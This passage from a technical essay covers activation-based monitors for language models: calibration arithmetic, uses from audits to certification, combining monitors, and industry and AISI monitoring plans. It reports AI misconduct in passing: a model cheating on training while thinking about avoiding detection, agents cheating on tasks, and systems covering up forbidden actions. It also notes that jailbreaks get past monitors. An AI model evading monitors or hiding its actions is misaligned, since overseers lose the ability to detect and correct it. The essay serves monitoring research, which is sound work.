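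| AUC lower | AUC recovers | The old lens no longer fits | Use the new lens and a new threshold |
| AUC lower | AUC stays low | The listed words no longer show the harm | Try other words, layers and positions, or train a probe |

If a probe trained on the known cases still separates them well, the model still has the information, but in a form the word list doesn't capture. If the probe also fails, the developer needs a different safeguard for that harm before releasing the update.

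A new threshold needs enough harmless cases. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If the true false-positive rate at that threshold were above α, the chance of seeing no higher score among the m cases would be less than (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05, which gives

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

Gao uses this formula to show that guaranteeing a 5% false-positive rate requires at least 59 harmless cases. A rate of 1% requires 299, and 0.01% requires almost 30,000. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent cases, too few to guarantee even a 10% rate, so the procedure set no threshold. Repeated runs of one task don't count as independent cases. The developer should also check the threshold on a second harmless sample, since Gao's false-positive rates nearly doubled between calibration and testing.

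The same arithmetic applies to the harmful cases. If the monitor flags all of 59 known positives, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar cases. With 30 positives, all flagged, the developer can be 95% confident only that it catches at least about 90%. Neither figure covers kinds of harm missing from the set, so the developer should add confirmed incidents to the set as they occur.

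Changes in traffic can shift the monitor's scores even when the model stays the same. A developer can detect these shifts early by tracking how often the alarm fires each week and having people review a sample of the flagged requests. A sudden fall in alarms deserves as much attention as a rise. After a fall, rerunning the monitor on known positives shows whether it can still detect them.

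## What such a monitor can be used for in practice

A monitor that needs retesting after every update can still be useful, depending on what its operator does with the results. An investigator looking for ideas needs only some harmful content to be readable (the existence claim). Other uses need this content to stay readable when models, inputs and attackers change (robustness), or need all the content that matters to be readable (coverage). The table orders five uses by how much they require of the readout.

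| Use | Claim it needs | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses in an audit | Existence | A few wasted hours | One lead fewer |
| Comparing versions of a model | Robustness between those versions | A needless delay | Later tests have to find the problem |
| Choosing conversations for review | Existence, with stable error rates | Review time and some loss of privacy | The conversation gets only the other checks |
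| Blocking replies automatically | Robustness, including against attackers | A user loses a legitimate answer | A harmful answer goes out |
| Certifying a model as safe | Coverage and robustness | A safe model stays unreleased | A harmful model reaches every user |

### Finding leads in an audit

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. According to Anthropic, descriptions from natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the training data responsible. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

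Researchers could check the language lead against the training data. The claim about avoiding detection is harder to check, because autoencoders make up details and no comparable record exists of what a model was thinking. A wrong lead wastes only a few hours if somebody tests it, but it could do more damage if it went into a public explanation of an incident untested. *AI safety at the frontier*, a series of research summaries on the forum LessWrong, describes autoencoders as already worth using in audits before release, as long as auditors check the results with other methods.

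Auditors may find hidden behaviour more effectively by prompting a model than by using readouts. When researchers gave AI investigators a range of tools for this task, the investigators did best with tools that sent the model varied prompts without examining its internals.

### Comparing versions of a model

A developer who has quantized a model may want to know whether the new version recognizes danger as well as the old one. An incomplete readout is enough for this comparison, as long as it measures the same thing in both versions.

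Prosvirnin and colleagues combine two of their scores into a measure for such comparisons, which they call Safety Headroom:

headroom = AUC of safety words − (AUC of compliance words − 0.5)

A fall in headroom is supposed to mean that the model recognizes danger less well, is more likely to comply with dangerous requests, or both. INT4 quantization lowered headroom by 0.088 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.052 in Qwen3-4B and 0.044 in Qwen3-8B. Yet all three models refused slightly more of the forbidden requests afterwards, and none gave more harmful answers.

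In the two larger models, nearly all of the fall came from compliance words, and the researchers acknowledge that changes in how often or how politely a model refuses can affect the measure. A developer who rejected these versions on headroom alone would have given up the memory savings for no clear benefit. If the developer had instead treated the fall only as a reason to test the model's answers, the same mistake would have meant generating a few hundred unnecessary replies.

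Readouts can also help show what fine-tuning has changed in a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. A neuron in an MLP module adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, and the J-lens can decode that vector into words. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using these words, the passages that activated each neuron most, and automated descriptions of the neurons. The chosen neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had trained into the models.

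They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone looking only at the models' answers would have seen accuracy fall and might have concluded the knowledge was gone.

### Sending conversations to closer review

When a monitor only selects conversations for review, a slower and more accurate reviewer can correct its false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones, and a language model then reviews everything it flags. If the reviewer recognizes 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones, then

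overall sensitivity = 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

overall false-positive rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

If 1,000 of a million daily requests are harmful, the reviewer has to read the roughly 51,000 requests that the monitor flags. It confirms 720 harmful requests and wrongly confirms about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 42% of the confirmed alarms are correct, compared with less than 2% of the monitor's original alarms.

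The reviewer can't catch the 200 harmful requests that the monitor missed, so the developer should set the monitor's threshold fairly low. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests wouldn't help much, since a sample of 10,000 would contain only about two of the 200. To find out what the monitor misses, the developer also needs incident reports, other monitors and tests with known harmful cases.

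### Blocking replies automatically

With automatic blocking, nobody checks the alarm before it affects a user. False alarms also affect some users more than others. If a toxicologist asked twenty questions in a day, and each independently had a 5% chance of triggering the alarm, there would be a 64% chance of at least one blocked answer. Stopping an agent halfway through a task might also leave files or accounts in a broken state.

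Automatic blocking also helps attackers, because they can see at once which phrasings get through. This makes it easier to find evasive inputs like the ones Mosafer optimized.

A model may also give too few harmful answers for blocking to help much. In the JADR tests, Gemma 2 9B gave so few that there was little harm left for blocking on its safety words to prevent. Blocking could prevent far more harm in the version of Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed, but that model's safety words were nearly useless as an alarm.

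An operator can respond less drastically to an uncertain alarm, for example by pausing an agent until someone approves its next step. Dong and colleagues inserted a warning into the model's reasoning, so the user still gets an answer even when the alarm is wrong.

### Certifying that a model is safe

Prosvirnin and colleagues write that "Passing the JADR screen is not a safety certification." A pass means only that the screen found no measurable loss of danger recognition or headroom, and that the model can go on to red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Certification needs coverage as well as robustness, because one wrong certificate affects every later conversation with the model.

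The researchers also say that their results don't justify a universal cutoff for the safety AUC. They recommend that each service set its own minimum, based on a model it has already approved, harmful prompts from its own field, and how much risk it can accept.

A universal cutoff on safety AUC could pass a model that gives more harmful answers and reject one that gives fewer. Among the models tested, Qwen3-8B had a slightly higher AUC than Gemma 2 9B but gave harmful answers three times as often. The difference in AUC is well within the margin of error, but any cutoff that passed only one of the two would have passed Qwen3-8B.

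### Combining a readout with other monitors

Most developers would add a word readout to monitors that already check a model's actions, outputs and written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring written reasoning works better than monitoring actions alone in practical settings, so a reasoning monitor is a sensible baseline for judging what a readout adds.

Suppose a reasoning monitor and a word-readout monitor each miss 20% of harmful cases, and either can raise the alarm. The pair misses a case only if both monitors miss it. If their errors are independent, the readout misses 20% of the cases that the reasoning monitor misses, so together they miss

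0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

If they miss exactly the same cases, the pair still misses 20%, and the readout has added nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation r between their misses, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. For two monitors that each miss a share m, the share that both miss is

m² + r · m(1 − m)

With m = 0.20, this is 0.04 + 0.16r. A correlation of 0.5 would leave 12% of harmful cases undetected.

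The readout's overall sensitivity therefore matters less than its sensitivity to the cases that the reasoning monitor misses. If the reasoning monitor misses 20% of harmful cases, a readout that catches half of those would reduce the total missed to 10%, even if it catches only 30% of all harmful cases. A probe that catches 80% of all cases but misses the same ones as the reasoning monitor would not reduce the total.

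Using both monitors also raises the number of false alarms. If each flags 5% of harmless cases and their errors are independent, the pair flags 9.75%. A fair test would tighten the thresholds until the pair flagged no more harmless cases than the reasoning monitor alone, but both monitors would then miss more harmful cases.

It is hard to predict how much the two monitors' errors overlap. A reasoning monitor fails when the model leaves something out of its text, and a readout doesn't depend on what the model writes. But lenses show what a model is disposed to put into words, so both monitors could miss a practised habit that the model can carry out without verbalizing it. The direct way to find out is to collect harmful cases that the reasoning monitor missed and count how many the readout flags.

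### Decoding the activations of a monitor

If a monitor is itself a language model, its activations can be decoded too. In July 2026, two researchers posted an experiment on LessWrong in which small open models judged transcripts of stronger AI agents, some of which had cheated on their tasks. The judges sometimes failed to report cheating, and the researchers wanted to know whether natural language autoencoders could still find signs of it in the judges' activations. The transcripts came from three collections, MALT, TRACE and Terminal-Wrench.

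They first decoded activations at eight evenly spaced positions in each transcript. A classifier trained on the words in the resulting descriptions beat the judge's verdict on MALT, but not on the other two collections. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters, given the same descriptions but no training for the task, did little or no better than chance on all three. Larger models did better on MALT, the only collection the researchers tried them on.

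The descriptions were mostly about the format and topic of the text at each position. For one task, the description of a cheating run mentioned code documentation, and the description of an honest run mentioned command-line output. Neither mentioned anything related to cheating. Choosing the positions that the judge attended to most didn't help.

The researchers got better results when they asked the judge whether the agent had cheated, then decoded the judge's activation at its yes-or-no answer. A trained classifier applied to the decoded descriptions beat the judge's stated answer on every set of transcripts except the original Terminal-Wrench set, which included the agents' full commentary.

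Even then, a probe on the activations performed best overall, and a classifier that read the judge's written reasoning found more of the missed cheating than one that read the autoencoder's descriptions. The descriptions revealed some cases that the written reasoning had not, so their errors only partly overlapped. This is some support for combining the two, though the written reasoning corrected more of the autoencoder's errors than the other way round.

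The researchers decoded the activations of a judge model as it read transcripts from other models, so the descriptions reflect how the judge understood an agent's behaviour, not what the agent was planning. They think decoding the agent's own activations is probably the main use for autoencoders, but leave it to future work. It would require training an autoencoder on a model capable enough for realistic coding, and the results could mislead if the agent can control its own activations.

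### What companies already run

The activation monitors that leading AI companies say they use are probes. The January 2026 edition of *AI safety at the frontier* calls them a practical and deployed part of safety systems, based on papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both companies use a probe for the first check and a language model for cases that need a closer look. Anthropic's system examines both the user's message and the reply, while Google DeepMind's examines only the user's input. On Google DeepMind's cyberattack tests, existing jailbreaks got past each method more than 1% of the time.

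Both systems monitor for people misusing a model and do not address misbehaviour by the model itself, such as learning to evade a probe during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes an internal monitoring system for that purpose, with activation probes as "Layer 0". The layers above are a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people responding at the end. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and uses red-teaming.

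Documented uses of decoded words and sentences have so far been in audits and investigations, such as the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe.

The J-lens is also still changing. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. This version mostly discards groups of activations that give poor readouts and filters out spurious tokens. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It is still one matrix per layer, so a monitor could switch to it easily, but the operator would have to set new thresholds. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

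### What Anthropic and the UK government plan

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words.

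The main reason to use such a monitor is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

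Another reason to use such a monitor is to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the explanation often depends on what the model was thinking at the time. The existence claim is enough for this use.

A decline in written reasoning makes a second monitor more valuable if that monitor still works. Suppose the share of harmful cases that a reasoning monitor misses rises from 20% to 40%. An independent readout with 80% sensitivity would then catch an extra 32 of every 100 harmful cases, up from 16. But the decline itself doesn't show that a readout would catch the missed cases. The J-lens experiments give some reason to think it might, since Claude relied on J-space to answer two-step questions without writing out the steps, but other kinds of reasoning that disappear from the text may not use J-space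 in this way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has come to a similar view. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, Taylor and colleagues interviewed experts and concluded that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. In its pre-release tests, AISI has since tracked the properties that make models monitorable. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

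AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Other evidence could include activations, but the primer warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the usual approach today is to have one advanced AI agent review the actions and written reasoning of another.

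In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to help the industry develop best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. AISI has no plans to require developers to use any particular monitor.
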